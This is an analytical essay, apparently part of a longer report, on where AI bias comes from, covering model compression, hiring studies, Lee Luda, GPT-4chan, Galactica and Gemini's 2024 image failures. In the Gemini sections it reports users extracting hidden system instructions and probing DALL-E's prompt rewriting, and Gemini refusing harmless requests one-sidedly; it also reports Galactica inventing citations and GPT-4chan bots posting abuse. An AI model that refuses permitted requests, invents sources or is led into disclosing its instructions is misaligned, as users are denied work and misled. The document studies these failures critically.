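An engineer who checks only the last column sees a loss of 0.4 percentage points and approves the smaller network, but the loss for the rare kind is 30 points. If the rare pictures show people from a small ethnic group, compression has made the program much worse for them. The training data were the same before and after, so they can't have caused the change.

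The data still matter, since the group's rarity is part of the reason it loses so much accuracy under compression. The imbalance in the training data seems to make this loss possible, and compression seems to bring it about. LeCun could reply that a balanced collection would have protected the group. Hooker would answer that the developer may not know the group exists, whereas anyone compressing a network can check which kinds of picture it now gets wrong.

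### Biased data and biased programmers

Biased data do not always produce a biased system. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a case in which prejudice in the data makes a model favour the group that suffered it. Suppose that men's and women's interview scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the score predicts how well a person will do the job. A prejudiced employer hires men who score above 60 and women who score above 80. The men it hires average 80 and the women average 90. A model trained on these employees' job performance, but not their interview scores, will predict that women do the job better. If the employer raises the cutoff for women to 90, the model's estimate for women rises to 95.

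This reversal happens only if the model learns from how people performed after they were hired. A model trained on the hiring decisions themselves would learn to favor men, as in label bias. So knowing that an employer was prejudiced is not enough to predict which group its software will favor.

A field experiment compared data with the people who write the software. For Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, about 400 machine-learning engineers each built a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university training course, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

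- The first received training data with a realistic sampling bias.
- The second received data without that bias.
- The third received the biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder, and a plain-language paper on correcting for the way the sample was selected.

Each program then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew, about 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

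Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. In their summary, they do not give the size of the reduction from better data, but they attribute a third of the benefit to the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when they had better data. Women, members of minorities and engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test did not write less biased programs. However, male engineers' errors tended to be similar, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's predictions.

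The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by reducing random error, but it did little to reduce errors that consistently favoured one group. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. However, most engineers given the paper did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

The experiment is good evidence for LeCun's view of sampling bias, since the researchers assigned the data at random. It is less useful for judging Gebru's objection, because the researchers had already chosen an objective test score as the target, so the engineers couldn't choose a bad stand-in such as medical costs. They also couldn't decide that the tool shouldn't be built. The study compared the effects of biased data and individual programmers' prejudices, but most of the choices that LeCun's critics had in mind fell into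 neither category.

### Rules without training data, and systems that did not work

Some software discriminates without learning from data. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for lessons. The list of names had no errors to correct, and the alphabetical order would have been harmless if there had been enough teachers.

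iTutorGroup's hiring rule was itself discriminatory. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, it programmed its software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant applied twice, changing only the date of birth to a later one, and received an interview offer only for the second application, which suggests that age caused the first rejection. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000.

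Commentators often list iTutorGroup among cases of AI bias in hiring. If the commission's account is right, the software applied a human prejudice because it was instructed to, not because it had learned the prejudice from examples, so collecting more data on older tutors would not have changed its decisions.

Raji returned to the subject with Kumar and other colleagues in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that people debating AI ethics usually assume a system works and ask whether it serves the right values, although many systems in use fail at their basic task. Some are built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others have engineering faults, break down in conditions their developers did not expect, or never had the abilities their sellers claimed. Amazon's recruiting tool fits this argument because its results were almost random.

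PULSE fits it too, if someone treats it as a tool for recovering a person's real appearance. The blurred picture doesn't contain enough information for that, so a white person who uses PULSE also gets a stranger's face. The failure is easier to see when the stranger is of another race. But some harmful systems work as intended, like the hospital algorithm, which predicted costs accurately.

Scholars now commonly accept both kinds of cause. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) treats data-driven and design-driven bias as a standard pair that reinforce each other, as the imbalance of cats and dogs and PULSE's search method did. Showing that training data caused a failure therefore does not rule out that a different method or setting would also have prevented it, and it does not answer Raji's complaint about testing. PULSE's developers could have discovered the problem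 by testing the tool on a few dozen varied faces before release, without knowing whether the data or the search was responsible.

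## Lee Luda, GPT-4chan and Galactica, 2021 to 2022: withdrawals in which the training text was the suspect

PULSE and the face-analysis programs learned from pictures, where prejudice shows mainly in whose faces are missing. People state their prejudices outright in text, so the inherited-bias account is most likely to hold for systems that learn to talk from human writing. Three such systems went offline or became hard to get in 2021 and 2022: Lee Luda, which a Korean company built from private messages; GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber deliberately trained on a hateful message board; and Galactica, which Meta trained almost entirely on scientific writing.

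### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, and The Korea Times (2021) reports that over 80 per cent of them were teenagers.

Luda's material came from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (2021), the country's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had collected the chats through two of its older apps, Textat and Science of Love. Science of Love analysed a couple's messages to estimate how fond the partners were of each other. *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Wooyoung Lee, 2021) gives the regulator's count as 9.4 billion chats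 from some 600,000 people, an average of nearly 16,000 each. Most press reports put the figure at 10 billion, but The Korea Times printed 100 billion. This is probably a translation error, because Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so 10 billion is expressed as 100 of those units.

The regulator found that Scatter Lab had used the chats both to develop Luda and to run it. In development, a model learned from the chats which replies tend to follow which remarks. In the running service, according to the regulator, Luda picked its replies from about 100 million stored sentences written by women in their twenties. Such a program ranks stored sentences by how well they fit the conversation, as XiaoIce did, rather than composing new ones, so each of Luda's replies was a sentence one person had once typed to another.

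Users soon published offensive replies from Luda. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) reports that Luda also called lesbians "disgusting", used a racial slur for Black people, and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them". South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reports that Luda said it "despised" gays and would "rather die" than live with a disability. The Star's *South Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021) also names the #MeToo movement as a target.

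The private chats are the obvious source of these remarks. If Luda could only repeat stored sentences, the racial slur must have been in one of them. The reply about trans people may not have been prejudiced when it was written, because a woman could have typed "Yuck, I really hate them" about cockroaches. The fault would then lie in the program that matched the sentence to the question, and searching the stored sentences for prejudice would not have caught this one.

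Hostile sentences need not have been common in the chats either. If one stored sentence in 10,000 expressed contempt for a minority, the store would have held 10,000 of them. When a user asked about that minority, the chatbot would favour these sentences over millions of harmless ones about dinner or homework, because they would fit the question better.

Some journalists blamed Luda's users instead. *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* reports that people on online forums shared ways to "educate" Luda with sexually abusive and discriminatory language, and that Luda took in what users wrote to it. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes the chatbot as "effectively hijacked by users". This is also the usual account of Tay, and it can be tested the same way. If users taught Luda, a phrase that one user typed should turn up in replies to other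 people. The regulator's findings count against this explanation, since they name chats from the two older apps as Luda's material. Users could still have influenced the output by asking leading questions, because the question affects which stored sentences fit as a reply.

Male users also manipulated Luda into sexual conversations, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Kim, 2021) calls this sexual harassment of the bot. The abuse is evidence about the users' behaviour, but it provides little evidence about the messages Scatter Lab used to build Luda.

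Scatter Lab announced on 11 January 2021, 19 days after the launch, that it was suspending the service. Kim and Kim give hate speech against LGBT people as the primary reason, and The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) reports a flood of complaints about it. But the company apologised for both the hateful remarks and a "lack of communication" about its use of customers' data, according to Vice's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning to Talk Like a Racist Asshole*. Pulse's *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) also names both issues. Hate speech is the best-supported reason for the suspension, and the privacy complaints probably contributed. The sexual abuse added to the controversy, but there is little sign that it was decisive in the suspension.

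The regulator's penalty can't have been a reason for the withdrawal, because it came on 28 April, after an investigation that began in mid-January. The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for eight violations of privacy law. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* notes that this was the first time the regulator had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information. Lee reports that the violations included collecting the information without consent and using it outside its stated purpose. Proper consent would not have changed what the messages contained, so a Luda built lawfully from the same chats could have made the same remarks.

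### GPT-4chan

There is no doubt about which text was used to fine-tune GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who explains papers on YouTube, presented the model in a video on 3 June 2022. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an existing language model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. This kind of fine-tuning continues to train the model to predict the next word, but on a smaller body of text. The hateful posts therefore had their effect in post-training, whatever GPT-J had already picked up in pretraining.

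The posts apparently came from a public collection covering three and a half years of the board, described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). The paper scored the posts with Perspective API, a Google service that rates how abusive a text is from 0 to 1, and found that 37 per cent scored above 0.5 for toxicity and 35 per cent above 0.5 for insults.

GPT-4chan can serve as a positive control, a test in which the suspected cause is known to be present, to check whether the expected effect follows. The effect did follow, and Kilcher said that the model "perfectly encapsulated" the board's mix of offensiveness, nihilism and trolling. He connected it to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in one 24-hour period, which by his count was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Andrey Kurenkov, who reconstructed the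 affair for The Gradient (2022), writes that users concluded they were dealing with a bot because it posted so often all over the board.

Kilcher publicised GPT-4chan's results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects about which many people hold false beliefs. GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice version, and Kilcher called it "more truthful" than any other GPT. Kurenkov points out that all these models did worse than random guessing. Suppose every question has four options, so that guessing scores 25 per cent, and a model that has learned popular misconceptions scores 20. Any training that makes the model answer at random instead will raise its score towards 25. Kurenkov expects that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more than fine-tuning it on 4chan posts did. In the version where models write their own answers,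 a true but irrelevant reply also counts as truthful.

Nobody seems to have published the more relevant comparison of how often GPT-J and GPT-4chan produce hateful text from the same prompts. The bots' posts are a poor substitute because they were replies on a board full of abuse, where the original GPT-J would probably have produced some too.

Kilcher made a similar point in his own defence. On the model's discussion page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, he challenged a critic to name a harm that would not also be possible with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or "a simple database of swear words". Kurenkov answers that GPT-4chan is already optimised for hate speech, which saves an abuser work. Both could be right. GPT-J can write a hateful sentence without training on /pol/, but the training presumably made such sentences much more frequent, especially in reply to ordinary questions that don't invite abuse.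 The missing comparison should therefore include harmless prompts as well as hateful ones.

A stricter experiment would also fine-tune GPT-J on the same number of posts from a harmless forum, because training on any forum will make a model write more like a forum user. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which a language model rewrote /pol/ posts to remove the abuse and a second model trained on the cleaned posts. The second model's replies passed as human 31 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent before the training, so a model can learn to write like forum users from text without the abuse.

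The evidence that the posts caused GPT-4chan's behaviour is good, even without a toxicity score. Kilcher made one known change to a known model, and the resulting model wrote like the text he had added. GPT-J is available to anyone who wants to run the missing comparison.

Kilcher had uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. After researchers complained, Hugging Face first limited access and then disabled it. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* that the company would probably have tried to discourage Kilcher "if the author would have asked us". But a staff member wrote in the discussion *Conditions for availability* that Kilcher had contacted the company a few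 weeks before the release, and that it should have asked him to delay.

The model's host therefore made the decision, not its developer, and did so because of misuse rather than an unexpected fault. Kilcher had warned in the documentation that the model was very likely to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic text. Critics objected mainly to what he did with it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the experiment "would never pass a human research #ethics board", according to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, observes that Kilcher presented himself as a kind of red-teamer, someone who provokes bad output to find a system's weaknesses.

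### Galactica

Galactica's developers chose its training text for quality, to find out whether a language model could work if they controlled what went into it. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 106 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Scientific papers supplied 83 per cent of them and general web pages only 1 per cent. Meta took down the public demo on 17 November 2022, three days after announcing it.

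If the inherited-bias account is right, such a model should be less prejudiced than one trained on the open web. Taylor and colleagues tested this with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50. They compared Galactica with a version of GPT-3 and with OPT, whose training data included a large collection of posts from Reddit:

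| CrowS-Pairs score | GPT-3 | OPT | Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62.6 | 65.7 | 51.9 |
| Race | 64.7 | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| Sexual orientation | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Age | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| All nine categories | 67.2 | 69.5 | 60.5 |

With this many pairs, the standard error of an overall score is about 1.3 points, so Galactica's lead is probably not due to chance. Galactica also produced less toxic text than the other models when given abusive prompts to continue. Taylor and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the rarity of stereotypes in scientific writing. But the models differed in more than their text, and the team concedes that it did not separate the effect of the papers from that of the example questions it had mixed into the training data. The selected text also did not remove the bias, since Galactica still preferred the stereotype in three pairs out of five. It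 scored worse than both other models on age, and worse than GPT-3 but slightly better than OPT on sexual orientation.

The outcry over the demo was mostly about invented science. The computer scientist Michael Black asked Galactica about subjects he knew and said its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. When he asked about building 3D models of clothed people from photographs, Galactica cited a paper and a code repository that did not exist and credited them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. Black attributed such errors to the model imitating the statistical properties of scientific writing rather than doing science.

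Galactica's way of producing references made it easy for the model to invent them. The developers had put a special marker around every citation in the training text. When the marker came up in use, the model predicted a title and an author piece by piece, without looking anything up. In a test on 1,869 citations, the largest version named the same paper as the original author 36.6 per cent of the time. Some of its other predictions may have been real and relevant papers. But a model that works this way can also join a likely author to a likely title, producing a false reference that it could not have copied from its training data.

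Taylor and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from TruthfulQA, on which Galactica scored 26 per cent and OPT 21. They argued that because Galactica's training text was carefully selected, "data alone" does not explain why language models struggle with the test. Galactica's low score supports this, although Kurenkov's warning about small differences near the level of guessing applies to its lead over OPT as well as to GPT-4chan's lead.

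It is less clear whether the demo produced prejudiced text. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) says that some of the output was "highly offensive" but gives no example. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) says that Galactica did not descend into racism and bigotry. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* cites a researcher who got no results at all for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". These blank results suggest that Meta had filtered the demo. If so, the filter hid the model's output where prejudice was most likely to appear and denied users an answer about a major disease. That would be a fault in the software around the model, not in the scientific papers it was trained on.

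Meta's official statement on the withdrawal only thanked users for their feedback and said that the demo was paused but researchers could still get the models. Yann LeCun, who had blamed the data in the dispute over PULSE, now blamed the public, writing that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, accused him of blaming the critics.

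A year later his colleagues said more. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta removed the demo so that people would not be "misled into using it", and that the gap between expectations and the state of the research had been too big. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, took more of the blame. In remarks that Willison (2023) quotes, he said that an overstretched team of eight had released a base model, one not tuned to be a safe assistant, "without checks". He also complained that journalists had asked it about subjects outside its domain. None of these explanations mentions prejudice in the training text.

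OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the Galactica demo closed. VentureBeat notes that ChatGPT also made false statements confidently, but OpenAI had warned of this in its announcement and kept the service running. Taylor says that the Galactica demo carried four disclaimers about invented content, so a warning alone does not explain why only Galactica was withdrawn. People were perhaps bound to judge Galactica more harshly for inventing sources because it promised to summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) likens its fate to that of "Microsoft's infamous racist chatbot", although the article is about the plausible nonsense Galactica produced.

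### When the text is shown to be the cause

A system trained on hateful text may plausibly have inherited its bias from that text, but showing this also requires a comparison with the same system trained without it. GPT-4chan comes closest to allowing that comparison because the model Kilcher started from is public. Galactica's rivals do not provide one. To show that scientific text lowered Galactica's stereotype scores, Meta would have had to train a second model of the same design on ordinary web pages.

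The regulator's investigation established where Luda's text came from, which no one outside Microsoft knows about Tay, but not whether prejudice in that text produced the hostile replies. Scatter Lab could have checked by deleting the hostile sentences from the store and asking the same questions again. The text was a cause if the insults stopped. If Luda still gave insulting replies made of harmless sentences, the matching program was also at fault.

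Because Lee Luda only repeated stored sentences, Scatter Lab could also have made a simpler check by looking up each notorious reply in the original chats and reading what the writer had been talking about. Models such as GPT-4chan and Galactica compose their own sentences, so there may be no original to look up, and an experiment is usually the only way to find out whether the training text was the cause.

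## Gemini's images of people, 2024: a correction for biased data that went too far

Lee Luda and GPT-4chan failed in ways that resembled their training text, but Google's chatbot Gemini did not. In February 2024, it drew too few white people, even among Nazi soldiers and nineteenth-century American senators, whereas image generators of that period usually drew too many. The best-supported explanation is that Google had added a correction for the usual skew and had not exempted requests for historical groups whose makeup is known.

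### Three weeks in February

Google's Gemini chatbot, formerly called Bard, began offering image generation at the start of February 2024. It passed users' requests to a separate image model, Imagen 2. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* collects users' posts and dates the first complaint to 9 February. A Reddit user had asked for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and received pictures of women who were not white, whereas OpenAI's DALL-E drew a white woman from the same prompt. On 19 February a former Google employee posted Gemini's pictures of Australian, American, British and German women, most of them women of colour. Posts about popes, Vikings and America's founders followed.

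These screenshots are a selected sample, as Tay's had been. Adi Robertson of The Verge therefore tried some requests on 21 February. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, reports these results:

| Request | Gemini's response |
|---|---|
| The Founding Fathers | Groups of almost exclusively white men |
| A US senator from the 1800s | Apparently three women of colour and an Asian American man |
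| A German soldier from 1943 | A refusal on a desktop computer; in a colleague's mobile app, a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman |
| An American president from the 1800s | A refusal |
| An American woman | Several women, two of whom looked white |

The failure was real, but it did not happen every time. The images of white founders differ from those that critics had posted. Gemini's output may have varied by chance, or Google may already have begun changing the system, since it announced that day that it was working on a fix.

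Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user's screenshot in which Gemini declined to draw a white family because it was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race". It drew a Black family when asked for one.

On 22 February Google paused the generation of all images of people in Gemini and promised an improved version soon, in a statement that Fortune (2024) reproduces. Fortune later linked the controversy to a $90 billion sell-off in the shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

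### Google's two causes

The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests it mistook for sensitive ones.

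The word "tuning" does not specify what Google changed. Engineers could have trained Imagen 2 further on more varied pictures, trained the chatbot further, edited its system prompt, or written software that added words to users' requests. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* describes the cause as a "fine-tuning" error, which would normally mean further training of the weights, but Raghavan did not use that term. Other developers use "tuning" more loosely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes correcting the same kind of skew by "just tuning the system prompt".

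The second cause is even vaguer. A model with fixed weights and fixed instructions does not become more cautious, so Google must have changed one of them or added a filter. Raghavan did not say which, or whether he meant the chatbot or Imagen 2. General caution also does not explain why Gemini would draw a Black family but not a white one. Human raters may have marked requests for white people as suspect more often, or the chatbot may have learned to associate such requests with racist writing, but nobody has published evidence for either. AP reasonably called Google's account a "partial explanation".

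Both causes are graded "stated by the developer". They are credible because Google admitted a fault in its own work and did not blame users, but outsiders could not check them after Google turned the feature off.

### Evidence that Gemini rewrote prompts

Most commentators concluded that the first cause was prompt rewriting, the automatic editing of users' requests. One source for this was Peter Gostev, an AI specialist who found a way to make Gemini reveal its hidden instructions about images. McKay, in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, reports that Gostev published his method about two weeks before the pause. Gostev observed that Google explicitly added different ethnicities to users' prompts. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) mentions another user who claimed to have extracted a similar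 description, but says only that Gemini "seems to" work this way.

A chatbot can invent plausible instructions when someone asks for its real ones. Invention would be unlikely if different people had obtained the same wording by different methods, but neither article reports such a comparison. But unlike later explanations, Gostev's finding came out before the pictures of Nazis and popes became famous, so he could not have fitted it to them.

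Gemini also showed signs of the rewriting when no one had asked about it. Know Your Meme reproduces a reply to a user who asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of computer chips. Gemini refused but offered a description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. The phrase would make sense if Gemini had treated words from its instructions as part of the user's message, but a chatbot can also make up such a phrase.

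Some reporters treated it as fact that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a chatbot that reworked requests before sending them to Imagen 2. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* also states, in the newsletter's own words, that Gemini rewrote prompts, and advertises an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why. Hassabis was less specific at a trade fair, where he said that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

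### The precedent of DALL-E 2

In July 2022 OpenAI announced that it was using the same method to make its image generator DALL-E 2 reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company said it applied the technique "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". Users were then 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

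OpenAI did not explain the technique, but a user, Andy Baio, worked it out the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes his test. Baio typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", so that any words the system added at the end would become the text of the sign. DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some prompts, and Offert and Phan comment that the company "did not fix the model but the user". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported the same behaviour.

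For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts. In the system card, OpenAI warns that rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, and reports that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to nonhuman things. Baum and Villasenor (2024) show in *Rendering misrepresentation* how much a request's wording could matter. When they asked for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT's longer prompt began with "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of their 20 pictures showed a mixture of skin tones. When they asked for "rich people", the longer prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little of it.

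The precedent makes it more likely that Google used prompt rewriting, because the method was known, needed few resources and was quick to add. But the precedent comes from another company, and commentators have still only inferred that Gemini used the method. The extracted instructions, the Fairchild reply and the industry's habits all support that inference.

### One request under this explanation

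If Gemini did rewrite prompts, Robertson's request for a senator would have gone through these steps:

1. Robertson typed "generate a picture of a US senator from the 1800s", which names neither race nor gender.
2. The chatbot received this request together with Google's instructions, one of which told it to name varied ethnicities and genders when a user had left them open.
3. The chatbot wrote several longer prompts, perhaps including "portrait of a Native American woman, a US senator, in nineteenth-century dress".
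4. Imagen 2 drew a picture for each prompt. It did not receive Robertson's own words, so nothing told it which details the chatbot had added.
5. The chatbot presented the pictures as "diverse" senators.

Under this explanation, both models followed their instructions, and the fault was that step 2 had no exception for requests about history. The first woman in the Senate took her seat in 1922, and a language model could probably have supplied that fact if the instructions had required it to check.

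The same steps do not explain the refusals, although Platformer attributes the refusals to rewriting. A request for "a white family" specifies race, so an instruction about requests that leave race open would not apply to it. Raghavan was right to list the refusals as a separate fault.

### An experiment with diversity instructions

An experiment on other models shows that added instructions can cause this kind of error. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) assembled 756 descriptions of groups of people in historical events and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders had taken part. They asked DALL-E 3 and an older model, Stable Diffusion, to draw each group with and without a phrase calling for diversity, and used a program to classify the faces. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had paused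 its generation of images of people.

The table below shows the effect of one of the phrases on race in DALL-E 3's pictures. The first column of figures gives the share of seven racial categories that the pictures correctly included or left out. The second gives the study's measure of excess diversity as a number of categories.

| Request to DALL-E 3 | Categories correct | Average excess of categories in a picture |
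|---|---|---|
| Without a diversity phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With the phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

Adding the phrase made the pictures less accurate, even though the model and its training data were the same in every row. The experiment therefore shows that such an instruction can cause historical errors, but not that Google used one. The drop in accuracy was moderate, partly because the pictures were often wrong without the phrase. OpenAI's own rewriting and mistakes by the program that classified the faces may have contributed to the errors in the first row.

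The last row is relevant to the first cause Google gave. When a language model first looked up who had taken part and added this to the prompt, accuracy rose above its original level, even though the prompt still contained the diversity phrase. An exception for cases with a fixed answer was therefore feasible with 2024 technology.

The study's best-known figures are averages over two diversity phrases: an 11.03 per cent loss of accuracy and a 181.66 per cent increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. The second figure needs some caution because it matches the average of the DALL-E 3 results alone, and most of it comes from the gender results, where the divergence without a phrase was small. For one phrase, the four gender figures for DALL-E 3 are identical to those for Stable Diffusion, probably because of a copying error.

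### The skew that the correction addressed

The inherited-bias account correctly describes the problem Google was trying to prevent. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) measured this bias in portraits that three earlier image generators made of people in a wide range of occupations. Black people appeared in 9 per cent of Midjourney's portraits, 5 per cent of Stable Diffusion's and 2 per cent of DALL-E 2's, but made up 12.6 per cent of American workers. Women made up 46.8 per cent of workers but a significantly smaller share of the people in all three sets of portraits.

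The study also entered the same prompts into Google's image search, where 5.41 per cent of the people in the results were Black. Stable Diffusion's figure was about the same, which is consistent with the models copying a shortage of Black people in the web's pictures. DALL-E 2's figure was significantly lower, so it had either learned from a more skewed set of pictures or exaggerated the skew.

Some of the skew came from developers' choices about which images to delete, rather than from society's pictures. OpenAI found that removing sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data sometimes made models generate fewer images of women than models trained on the original data. The DALL-E 3 system card notes that women were over-represented in the sexual images that such filters remove. OpenAI had to correct for the bias its filtering had added.

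The skew also did not always favour white people or men. More than half of the people in Stable Diffusion's portraits were Asian. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that, compared with American labour statistics, white people were heavily under-represented in images of nurses, housekeepers and childcare workers. Before its correction, DALL-E 3 produced images of people who were mostly white, young and female. Reducing the number of white men in every picture would therefore make some of the errors worse.

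These studies did not measure Imagen 2, but it is reasonable to infer that Gemini would have shown a similar skew without Google's tuning. Raghavan wrote that Gemini had users all over the world, who might want to see a range of people when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. He did not mention training data in his explanation, and his reason for varying the pictures would apply even if the data were perfectly balanced.

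### Why the data were a reason for the correction and not the fault

Gemini's errors came from tuning that pushed too strongly against bias in its training data. If the training pictures contained too many white people, they pushed Gemini towards drawing white senators and white German soldiers, which would have been correct. SecurityWeek therefore gets the direction wrong when it describes Google's generator as amplifying biases in its training data.

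An invented example separates the two influences. Suppose that an instruction makes the chatbot pick one of six ethnic groups at random for every picture, and that the image model always obeys. The numbers of white people in 100 pictures might be:

| | Doctors today | German soldiers in 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed training data, no instruction | 90 | 98 |
| Balanced training data, no instruction | 60 | 98 |
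| Skewed training data, with the instruction | 17 | 17 |
| Balanced training data, with the instruction | 17 | 17 |

Once the instruction is in place, better training data makes no difference to the images of soldiers. Removing the instruction corrects those images immediately but makes the images of doctors skewed again. An exception for historical requests would correct the images of soldiers without changing those of doctors.

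The training data still contributed indirectly to the failure, because image generators had drawn too many white people and this gave Google's staff a reason to add the correction. Without that skew, Google might not have added it, in which case the soldiers would have been white. The skew is therefore a cause in the wider sense of the counterfactual test, but no public evidence supports the inherited-bias account of the historical pictures. The one-sided refusals are harder to classify, because their cause is unknown and could include human ratings.

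No sudden event triggered the pictures either. Complaints began within about a week of the launch, so the fault was probably there from the first day. The widely shared posts of 19 to 21 February explain only when Google withdrew the feature.

### A flawed fix or a political outlook

People who agreed that the correction had gone too far disagreed about why Google had let it. One explanation was haste. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing", Fortune reports. Dave Willner, an outsider to Google who had led trust and safety at its main rival, OpenAI, told Platformer that the fix was inelegant and that Google's staff had probably not had the resources to do it properly in the time available.

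The pattern of errors supports this explanation. Nobody has suggested a political aim that images of racially varied Nazis would serve. Robertson pointed out that the invented senators erased a real history of discrimination, which a company trying to promote minorities would probably not want. Other companies' tools had similar faults. Baum and Villasenor mention that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers. GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* found that DALL-E refused to draw an American soldier in the Second World War but would draw one in the First, so inconsistent caution was not limited to Google or to race.

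Critics on the right attributed the pictures to a political outlook. The investor Paul Graham, whom McKay quotes, called them a "self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture". Elon Musk blamed a "woke mind virus". He also had a commercial interest, and posted a cartoon that contrasted his company, xAI, with Google and OpenAI.

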